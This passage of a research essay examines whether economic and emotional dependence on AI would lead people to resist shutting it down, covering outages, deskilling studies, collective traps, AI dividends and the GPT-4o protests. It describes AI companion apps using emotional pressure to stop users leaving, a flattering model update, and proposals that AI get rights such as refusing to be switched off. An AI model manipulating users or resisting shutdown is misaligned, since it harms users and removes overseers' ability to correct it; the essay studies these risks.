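These episodes could understate or overstate the effects of a real shutdown. People who expect a service back by the evening can put off the work that needs it, and they can usually switch to a rival in the meantime. Neither would help in a year without any AI. But an outage comes without warning, whereas over a year people would hire, retrain and reorganise. The studies are good evidence that few jobs collapse within hours, but much weaker evidence about anything longer.

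### Doctors and students without AI

An outage of a few hours is also too short to reveal whether people have lost skills. The best evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen while they work.

In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to assist with colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

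That is six fewer patients in every hundred in whom the doctor found something worth removing. If AI caused the drop, it would be an alarming loss of skill in so short a time. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

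A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
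|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues reported that these doctors did no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The Norwegian study makes the Polish result less worrying but doesn't overturn it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are still compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it and may never have done so.

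Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better on later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors.

There is firmer evidence from classrooms that AI can hinder learning, because researchers have randomly assigned students to use it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one could use it. The paper also analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative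 AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

Using AI can also reduce how much professionals learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such experiments, reports that the engineers who used AI scored 17% lower in a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster at the task.

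Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Those given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study who delegated the task also learned less than those who stayed involved.

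In both experiments people chose for themselves how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. The results therefore don't show that AI is harmless when people ask it for explanations. A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same problem. People who had asked for AI's help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had never asked, but some of those who asked may have done so because they were worse at puzzles.

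Even brief use of AI can make people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for full answers. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had been using it did worse on these and gave up more easily. People don't forget how to do fractions in one sitting, so they probably lost motivation to try rather than skill. If so, some of the apparent dependence in short experiments might disappear after a few days of working without help.

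Most of these experiments involved people who had not yet learned a skill, so they support the worry about beginners more than the worry that experts forget. They also lasted only a single session, or a few weeks at most. The models of collapsing skill in the previous section depend on what happens over years, and there is still almost no evidence about that.

### Relying on the same few suppliers

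Users can get through an outage at one company by switching to another, if the others are still working and have enough computing power for the extra customers. But the market is fairly concentrated. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* summarises a March 2026 paper that puts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at nearly 80% of the market for large language models combined. This concentration would matter little if users could switch in an afternoon and only one of the three failed at a time.

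AI providers could fail together if they shared a supplier. In Wu's registry, 27% of the developer-facing disruptions with a stated cause began at a cloud computing company that the AI provider relied on. But 95% of the providers' status reports give no cause, so the true share could be very different. A firm that pays for two AI services as a precaution may not be able to find out whether both run in the same data centres.

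Banks and funds seem reasonably safe from the failure of a single AI service. Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown was "unwarranted because competing tools are available", since big financial institutions generally use several. Cheng worries more that most traders could follow one AI tool that had poor information. The whole market would then move the wrong way, and the few who noticed might be ignored.

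Regulators share this concern. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a talk at a conference on systemic risk, cites industry surveys in which more than 40% of private investors use generative AI for investment decisions, and describes the harm this might do as largely unexplored. Shared mistakes are also more relevant to the loss of control than outages are. Everyone notices when a service goes down and has a reason to fix it, but a fault common to all the leading systems could go unnoticed for a long time.

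### What would stop tomorrow

If every generative AI service stopped tomorrow, most American work would probably continue almost as before. In most industries, fewer than one in five employees use AI daily, and it is still easy to find people who do the same tasks without it. Customer-support staff would manage, perhaps better than they did before they had AI. Doctors would still perform colonoscopies, but if the Polish study is right, they would miss more growths than they did before they had AI.

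Without AI, work would slow down where people use it to produce something new, especially in software and financial analysis. Much existing software would keep running, as the trading programs did, but updates would arrive late. The OpenAI product that AI agents wrote might get almost no updates.

Only services that need a model's answer to each request, such as customer-service chatbots and coding agents, would stop immediately. The harm would depend on whether the company still had people to answer the phone, and no survey of AI use records that.

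None of these studies covers power grids or armed forces, where even a short interruption could be dangerous, and they leave out the older kinds of AI that banks use to detect fraud. The national figures could therefore be reassuring even if a few essential services were already very hard to run without AI, because a control room with a dozen staff would barely affect an average over all working hours.

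Another way to measure reliance is to offer people money to go without AI for a month and see how much they demand. This would capture benefits that estimates of time saved miss, such as advice outside work. But each person would give up AI while their bank, employer and doctor kept it, so adding up the amounts would not give the cost of everyone losing AI at once.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns whether people could still do their jobs without AI. A survey that finds 16% of employees using AI daily doesn't distinguish those who could return to the old way of working the next morning from those who never learned it. Finding out would require testing the same workers without AI year after year and counting how many newcomers still learn to do the job unaided.

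## Why would people who rely on AI defend it?

Someone who would lose income or medical care if AI stopped has a reason to want it to keep running. But that person could pursue any of three political aims, some of which threaten human control much more than others.

The most modest reason to defend an AI system is to keep one's own access to it. The Italian programmers who got around the ChatGPT ban in 2023 wanted their tool back, but that doesn't mean they would have opposed stricter rules for its maker. A hospital might ask for an exemption from a shutdown, or a year's notice, without disputing that the shutdown was right. Too many exemptions would weaken the shutdown, but most of the people asking for them would be satisfied with a safer replacement.

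Opposing a general shutdown goes further. A company that lobbies against any law that would let the government switch off a dangerous model is trying to take that option away from everyone, including people who never use AI. Premise 4 depends on enough opposition of this kind.

Some people might also support giving AI systems more authority, or legal rights, such as the right to own property or refuse to be switched off. Economic dependence explains this support less well, because patients can benefit from a hospital's AI without wanting it to own the hospital. Still, a firm could profit if the law let its AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, and some users may grow attached to a particular AI. Legal rights could obstruct a shutdown long after the people who campaigned for them had stopped needing the system.

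Only the last two aims threaten human control directly.

### When everyone depends on AI equally

An imaginary economy of 1,000 firms shows how people can depend on AI without opposing a shutdown. Each firm gains $10 million a year from using AI, but its use also adds to a shared danger and so costs every firm, including itself, an expected $20,000 a year.

A firm deciding alone is 9.98 better off with AI, whatever the others do. But when all of them use it, each has an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 and ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had AI. Every firm would therefore vote for a ban that covered them all, even though none would give up AI alone. This is a *collective trap*, in which each person is better off using a product given that others use it, though all would prefer that nobody did.

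A ban leaves the firms under it better off only if it covers more than 500 of them. If a country with 100 firms banned AI by itself, each would lose 10 and avoid a loss of only 100 × 0.02 = 2. Firms that lobby against a national ban may therefore be worried about foreign rivals, and might welcome a treaty that also covered those rivals.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 firms gain 100 each instead of 10.

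| Firms | Gain from AI | Loss when all use it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary firms | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 50 large winners | 100 | 20 | +80 |

The large winners would fight the ban, even though total losses of 20,000 exceed total gains of 14,500. In principle, the ordinary firms could pay them to accept it. Full compensation would total 50 × 80 = 4,000. Each ordinary firm would pay about 4.2 and still be 5.8 better off, but each would rather let the others pay.

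Underestimating the danger can have the same effect. If every firm gains 10 from AI but thinks the danger is less than half its real size, each expects AI to help it more than harm it and votes against the ban.

In this example, dependence alone does not produce political defenders. Unequal stakes do, and so does disbelief in the danger.

This lesson gets more complicated if staff have lost the skills to work the old way. Suppose going back would cost each firm an extra 12 in the first year. Stopping would then cost 22 that year and prevent a loss of only 20. Firms that looked just one year ahead would all oppose the ban, even if they fully understood the danger and wished nobody had ever started. Over two years the ban would cost 32 and prevent losses of 40, so more patient firms would still vote for it.

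### Social media users who want out

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a trap of this kind among US college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked the students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a random draw would set a real offer, which they would receive only if their answers implied they would accept it.

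*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok on their own and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would pay an average of $24 for all the participating students at their university, themselves included, to quit TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram. Like the 1,000 firms, they would be better off if they all quit, even though each would lose by quitting alone.

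People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did. 83% of TikTok non-users would pay something for a joint deactivation. The students felt no such pressure about Maps, which has no social features, and only 5% wanted a world without it.

It is less clear that most users would vote to close the platforms. Judging by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if everyone left. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users. The two measures rank the platforms differently by how trapped their users are, but both show that many heavy users would not defend the product. All participants were students, who may worry more than older people about missing out.

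Some uses of AI probably resemble TikTok. A job applicant may have AI polish every letter only because other applicants do, and might welcome a rule against it. The hospital's AI is more like Maps, since the hospital's patients benefit whether or not other hospitals have one. If people use AI mostly to keep up with others, many of those who depend on it could support restricting it for everyone.

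However, students notice the harm from social media every day, whereas a shared risk of catastrophe may be invisible until the catastrophe happens. Firms could be in the same position as the 1,000 in the example without knowing it.

People can also want to leave a platform without organising to leave it. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, but Bursztyn and colleagues call it an open question whether people will widely adopt such schemes. A platform can also attract users by making things worse for people who don't use it. TikTok, for example, hides the comments on its videos from people without an account.

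### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. Each member who contributes time or money receives only a small part of the benefit it produces, and members benefit from what others contribute even if they contribute nothing themselves. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to make acting alone worthwhile.

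Suppose a lobbying campaign costing 60 would decide whether the 1,000 firms face a ban. Defeating the ban is worth 80 to each of the 50 large winners, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. The 950 ordinary firms would each gain 10 from the ban, or 9,500 in total, but none would spend 60 to gain 10. They could split the bill at about 0.06 each, but each could hope that the others would cover it. They would win a simple vote by 950 to 50, so the outcome depends heavily on whether votes or money count for more.

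Olson's theory suggests that the main defenders of AI would be the companies that sell it and a few customers with a great deal to lose. In Critch's story, by contrast, the people who need the companies to survive help prevent a shutdown. Patients who would die without an AI have as much at stake as anyone, but they are scattered and often ill. Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they did so mainly by offering members something extra, such as insurance, or by making membership compulsory, as some trade unions did.

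Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. Manufacturers led that campaign, while many smokers wanted to quit. The industry delayed regulation for a long time but didn't prevent it, so a well-funded minority can eventually lose. With AI, however, a delay might be enough for humanity to lose control.

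### Doubting the danger

In *Takeover Not Required*, MIRI imagines a small team of researchers who discover that the only way to avert a catastrophe is to turn off the internet for three days. They would have to persuade people on the left, people on the right and the governments of rival powers, and no authority has the trust of all these groups. People also know roughly how much harm a shutdown could do, since some 700 people died when the Texas power grid failed in 2021. MIRI expects opponents to call the threat exaggerated or even invented.

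Unequal stakes and disbelief in the danger can reinforce each other. The 50 large winners don't have to outvote the other 950 firms if they can convince them that the danger is less than half its actual size. An industry could therefore gain more by spending money to spread doubt than by lobbying. Tobacco companies spread doubt in this way when they disputed the link between smoking and cancer.

People who rely on AI may also talk themselves into doubting that it is dangerous. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people tend to adopt ideologies that make sense of what they are already doing. He imagines a world with about twenty leading AI companies, in which people gain an advantage over one another by using AI that is misaligned but does not seek power. Those who profit from it come to believe that AI should have rights, or even that it should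 succeed humanity. Others decide that they don't care what happens in twenty years. They choose AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status.

In Davidson's scenario, each user gains influence relative to other people, while humanity as a whole loses influence to AI. This is another collective trap, but the users no longer want to escape it because their beliefs have changed. The scenario is the clearest account of how people who began by wanting to keep a profitable tool could end up supporting more authority for AI.

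Opinion among the people who run AI companies could also shift without anyone changing their mind. Davidson points out that people who worry about the danger would start fewer of these companies, so a larger share would be run by people who don't.

Davidson wrote the scenario as the strongest case he could make for a view he doubts. He thinks cultural changes this large are unlikely, partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. He also thinks people who were sure of a wonderful life would take fewer risks with it.

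One reply to Davidson considers how AI-made entertainment might change people's beliefs. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. If AI could make every side's case equally entertaining, people might choose whichever side they liked, which for most would probably be the human side.

It is hard to test whether profiting from AI makes people doubt its dangers. A survey might find that AI investors worry less about AI than other people do, but they may have invested because they were less worried.

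### Benefits that create their own defenders

There is better evidence that people defend benefits they already receive, which political scientists call *policy feedback*. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut welfare spending much less than they had hoped. Part of his answer was that the programmes had created groups that relied on them. A cut would hurt these groups noticeably, while each taxpayer would save only a little.

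Thatcher was able to cut back Britain's earnings-related state pension partly because it was only about eight years old and few people were drawing much from it. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to restrict an AI service in its first years than after a generation has planned around it.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) showed that the US pension system, Social Security, helped turn older Americans into one of the country's most politically active groups. The program gave them an income, the time to take part in politics and a shared interest. They were especially active when politicians threatened to cut their benefits. Poorer people are usually less politically active than richer people, but when the issue was Social Security, poorer pensioners were more active because it made up more of their income.

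This is the best historical support for premise 4, since the people who depended most on the system did the most to defend it. But the pensioners knew what they received and who was threatening it. Someone whose bank uses AI to stop fraud may never know it does, and would then have no reason to write to a politician until the service fails. The pensioners also hadn't been told that their pensions might cause a catastrophe. Campbell's findings suggest that people would resist losing what AI gives them, but not that they would ignore a warning they believed.

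Oil-funded rentier states suggest that payments can also make people politically passive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on work by Beblawi and Luciani (1987) to argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the state uses its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous AI running could manage with a few powerful defenders, as long as nearly everyone else stayed passive.

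### The Alaska dividend

In Alaska, we can see whether people who receive a payment also defend its source. In 1976, the state set up a permanent fund that receives at least a quarter of the state's oil revenue. According to BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017), the state has paid out part of the fund's earnings since 1982, in equal amounts to adults and children who have lived there for more than a year. Jay Hammond, the governor who helped create the fund, thought its survival depended on these payments. Several of his former allies quote his warning, "As go dividends, so goes the Permanent Fund," in the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaskans have a right to consent to PFD and fund changes*.

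In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Hammond (1999), in the *Official Election Pamphlet*, urged voters to put the state's interests before their own and not to "hand politicians our checkbook". The supporters' statement in the same pamphlet appealed openly to self-interest and promised that a yes vote would guarantee the dividend and a no vote would lose it. About 83% voted no.

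Alaskans seem to have grown more protective of the dividend as it became more important to them. Harstad (2017), in *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*, found that 79% of the 1,004 voters polled considered it an important source of income for people in their community, up from 48% in a 1984 survey. To pay for state services, 58% preferred a sales or income tax, and 27% preferred using the fund. A group that supports research into basic income commissioned the poll, but the 1999 vote supports the same conclusion.

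Alaskans wanted to protect their dividend, but they did not extend this loyalty to the oil companies. When Harstad asked voters whether the state should halve the dividend or reduce the industry's tax credits, four times as many chose to reduce the credits.

Cutting a tax credit is much milder than closing an oil field, though, and the poll didn't cover closures. Closing the fields wouldn't have ended the dividend either, because the fund earns its money from investments. Alaska therefore shows that people will defend a payment and the fund behind it, but not what they would do if shutting down the industry also ended the payment.

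Even a popular payment is not safe from politicians. Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend in 2016.

### Giving citizens a share of AI profits

Politicians and AI companies have proposed similar payments from AI. The proposals may well be popular, since nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI firms to make some kind of transfer (Diamant 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*).

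OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a national fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. AI companies would provide some of the initial money (The Next Web, 2026), and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses that adopt AI. In June, US senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the value of Sanders's fund at about $7 trillion and the first yearly payment at about $1,000 a person. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

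Some supporters of sharing AI profits with the public hope it will make AI more popular. As unease about AI grew among his voters, President Trump said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). After OpenAI's chief executive suggested giving the public a 5% stake, the critical blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* called the idea a transparent way to align everyone with the profits of AI companies.

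Whether such a stake would lead people to defend AI depends partly on what the fund owns. Norway's oil fund invests in thousands of companies worldwide (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), so Norwegians would keep most of their wealth if their oil industry closed. Sanders's fund would start out holding stock in AI companies, which could lose most of its value in a lasting shutdown. Its recipients would therefore have a much stronger reason to defend the AI industry than Alaskans have to defend the oil industry.

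For now, though, $1,000 a year is too little to make someone accept a danger they believe is real. US regulators commonly value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. At that rate, it is worth giving up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death. The payment would mainly influence people who already thought the danger was smaller than that, unless it changed what they believed, as Davidson suggests.

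A much larger payment could have a different effect. If AI had replaced most jobs and people lived on the dividend, they would be in the position of Campbell's poorer pensioners, who defended their benefits most actively.

The government might become a more effective defender of AI than the recipients. A $7 trillion fund spread over the whole population gives each person a small stake, but the government has a very large one and the power to decide whether a shutdown happens. Zuckerman warns that a public fund might just protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

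In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders presents public ownership as a way to gain control. The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, which it could use to block harmful decisions. These powers could make it easier to stop a dangerous system. But a government that used them against a very profitable system would also cut a yearly payment to every voter.

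## What happened when users lost a model they relied on?

GPT-4o is the clearest case so far of users organising to keep an AI running. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for almost 15 months. The company withdrew it in August 2025, brought it back within days after users protested, and withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests.

### Removal, return and retirement

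On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a routine they depended on for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. One post crediting GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes. On X, users protested with the hashtag #Keep4o.

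Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows" had been a mistake.

GPT-4o's return lasted six months. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It also said that newer models now offered more of what those users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

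Platformer put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025, so the 0.1% still using GPT-4o would be about 700,000 people if OpenAI meant all weekly users, and fewer if it meant daily users. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share of them using it was higher than 0.1%.

The protests resumed. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with Altman in February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman acknowledged that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", but OpenAI retired the model on schedule. A few days later, a petition to reinstate it had 21,900 signatures, or about 3% of 700,000, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*

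### Tool or friend?

The most careful study of the August protest is Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, made by 381 accounts on X over nine days. Two researchers independently read every post and looked for ten signs of dependence or attachment.

About 13% of the posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, in which people rely on the model as a tool. One user said the sudden loss was a huge blow to their creative business. About 27% showed relational attachment, in which people treat the model as a companion, and 6.3% showed both. Well over half the posts showed none of the ten signs.

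Even the 13% overstates economic dependence, because Lai's definition of instrumental dependency also covers people who felt valued or understood by the model. There were 143 posts of that kind, and only 55, or 3.7% of the total, about getting work done.

Attachment also made it harder for users to accept a substitute. A firm can switch to another model that works as well, but one user who called the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who saw their companion this way couldn't move it to another company, so they could only press OpenAI to bring the model back.

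Lai also asked why private grief and frustration turned into a public campaign. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as the rest to talk about rights, consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 16 made a point about rights. Lai's explanation is that people resist more when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, so the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn individual complaints into a shared cause.

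That is plausible, but the study found only an association. It compared different descriptions of the same event, rather than people who had lost a choice with people who had kept it. Someone who already thought of software in terms of rights might be more likely to write "forced". The search method may also have created part of the link. Lai used a computer to search for set phrases, counting "removed without consent" as a sign of lost choice and "consent" as a sign of a protest about rights, so the first phrase could count as both. The search also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought mentioned a loss of choice.

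The sample may not be typical of GPT-4o's users either. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Attachment may also vary between countries. Naito examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) and found signs of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito coded them with help from GPT-5, and the sample is too small to show much about either culture.

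### What the protesters asked for

A much larger study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers both withdrawals. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of about ten posts per account.

Attachment was again a common reason for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 11% mentioned help with work, study or other everyday tasks, or a shared history of working with the model, and most of those also mentioned trust or a relationship.

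Just under half the posts that Wu could interpret made a demand, and many made more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying attached users as deluded or addicted | 13% |
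| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Allow more notice or provide better replacements | 12% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 1% |

Most of these demands were modest. A separate petition with about 1,200 signatures, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, would have let OpenAI keep GPT-5 as the default as long as subscribers could switch back to GPT-4o. Its supporters wanted to keep their own access, which is the least threatening of the three aims that defenders of AI might have.

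The demand to stop changing the model's behaviour is more relevant to human control. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and some users wanted it removed. But the 21% also includes complaints about other changes, so the number who objected to safety measures is unknown. The 12% who raised rights and welfare are also hard to interpret, because the category combines rights for AI with rights for its users.

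These percentages are provisional. Wu defined the categories, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into them. So far, Wu has reported checks on the reasons but not on the demands in the table. For those checks, one other person and five AI models also sorted 200 posts. The person usually agreed with the majority of the models, though less consistently in some categories. Wu is the sole author, and no university or research institute backs the project, so checks by other researchers would be especially valuable.

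### Were the newer models less caring?

Many protesters complained that the newer models felt cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The 14 scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree growing dependent on an AI. The models produced 2,100 replies, and an AI judge scored each one out of ten.

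| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could have been due to chance, but the other two differences were too large for that. The most worrying result came from a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

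If these scores are right, some protesters were defending a model that was more likely to miss that a user was in danger. They probably couldn't have known this, since someone in distress can't easily judge whether a chatbot has recognised the danger.

There are good reasons to doubt the finding about empathy, though. The first author's company runs the AI judge, and no human experts checked its scores. The scripted user sent the same messages whatever the model replied, so no rapport could develop. The test also used the smallest GPT-5 model, not GPT-5.2, which most people were using by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

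Users may also have missed something other than empathy, such as a particular tone or sense of humour. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer said that a model's character changes with each training run because of random factors. If so, OpenAI could not have recreated GPT-4o's character exactly.

### Products that encourage reliance

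Some chatbots discourage people from leaving, and companies that sell AI companions generally earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then tried to leave, 200 times on each app.

On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer if they left. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no such replies, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

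The researchers then tested whether this pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told there was "one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Other kinds of pressure made people angry enough to argue.

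In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a tactic that briefly prolongs a conversation may also lose the company customers. The study is strong evidence that some companies' products use tactics meant to keep people talking, but it doesn't show that these tactics create lasting dependence.

ChatGPT was not among the six apps, and general-purpose assistants may encourage reliance less obviously. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. Some people, for example, had Claude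 write every message to a romantic interest and apparently sent them unchanged.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In the most extreme cases, users asked for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits.

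Users rated these conversations positively more often than average. Companies train AI models partly on what people approve of, so training could unintentionally make models more willing to take over people's decisions. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common among the conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people were sending ratings.

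The study measured whether people gave up control over their beliefs, values and personal choices, so it would not necessarily count a programmer who could no longer write code without Claude. The low rate in software development therefore doesn't mean that programmers rely on AI less. Emotional reliance and economic dependence may affect quite different people.

### Why the protest succeeded only once

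The August reversal is evidence for premise 4, the claim that people who would lose from a shutdown defend the system. Scattered users with no obvious funding helped change a large company's decision within days. Olson's theory predicts such groups will struggle to organise, but posting a complaint takes a minute, and someone who is grieving or angry may do it without expecting to change anything. People attached to an AI may therefore be easier to mobilise than people who would only lose money.

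The protesters also had some influence after August. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth. The protesters still lost their model, but these changes may have made its successors easier to become attached to.

However, this was a fairly small concession for OpenAI. It could restore GPT-4o for paying customers, some of whom were threatening to leave, and still move everyone else to GPT-5. By February most users had spent six months with newer models. Dependence on GPT-4o had shrunk because users had an alternative, and too few people still wanted it to make OpenAI change course again.

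Users also didn't have to give up AI. They could switch to a newer model or a rival's, which is usually far easier than doing without any. GPT-4o remained available to developers through OpenAI's API, a service that lets other programs use its models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Yiwen Wu notes that the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, leaving an older one from November 2024. The difference between the two versions could matter a great deal to someone who had lost a companion, but much less to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

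The case is even weaker evidence about what people would do if a model were dangerous, because OpenAI never asked users to give up GPT-4o for safety's sake. It justified the retirement by pointing to better successors and low usage. The model had raised safety concerns, though. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and in November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Naito argues that attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially harder. The complaints about switching models in sensitive conversations support this, but the retirement suggests that a company can overcome this difficulty once most users have moved on.

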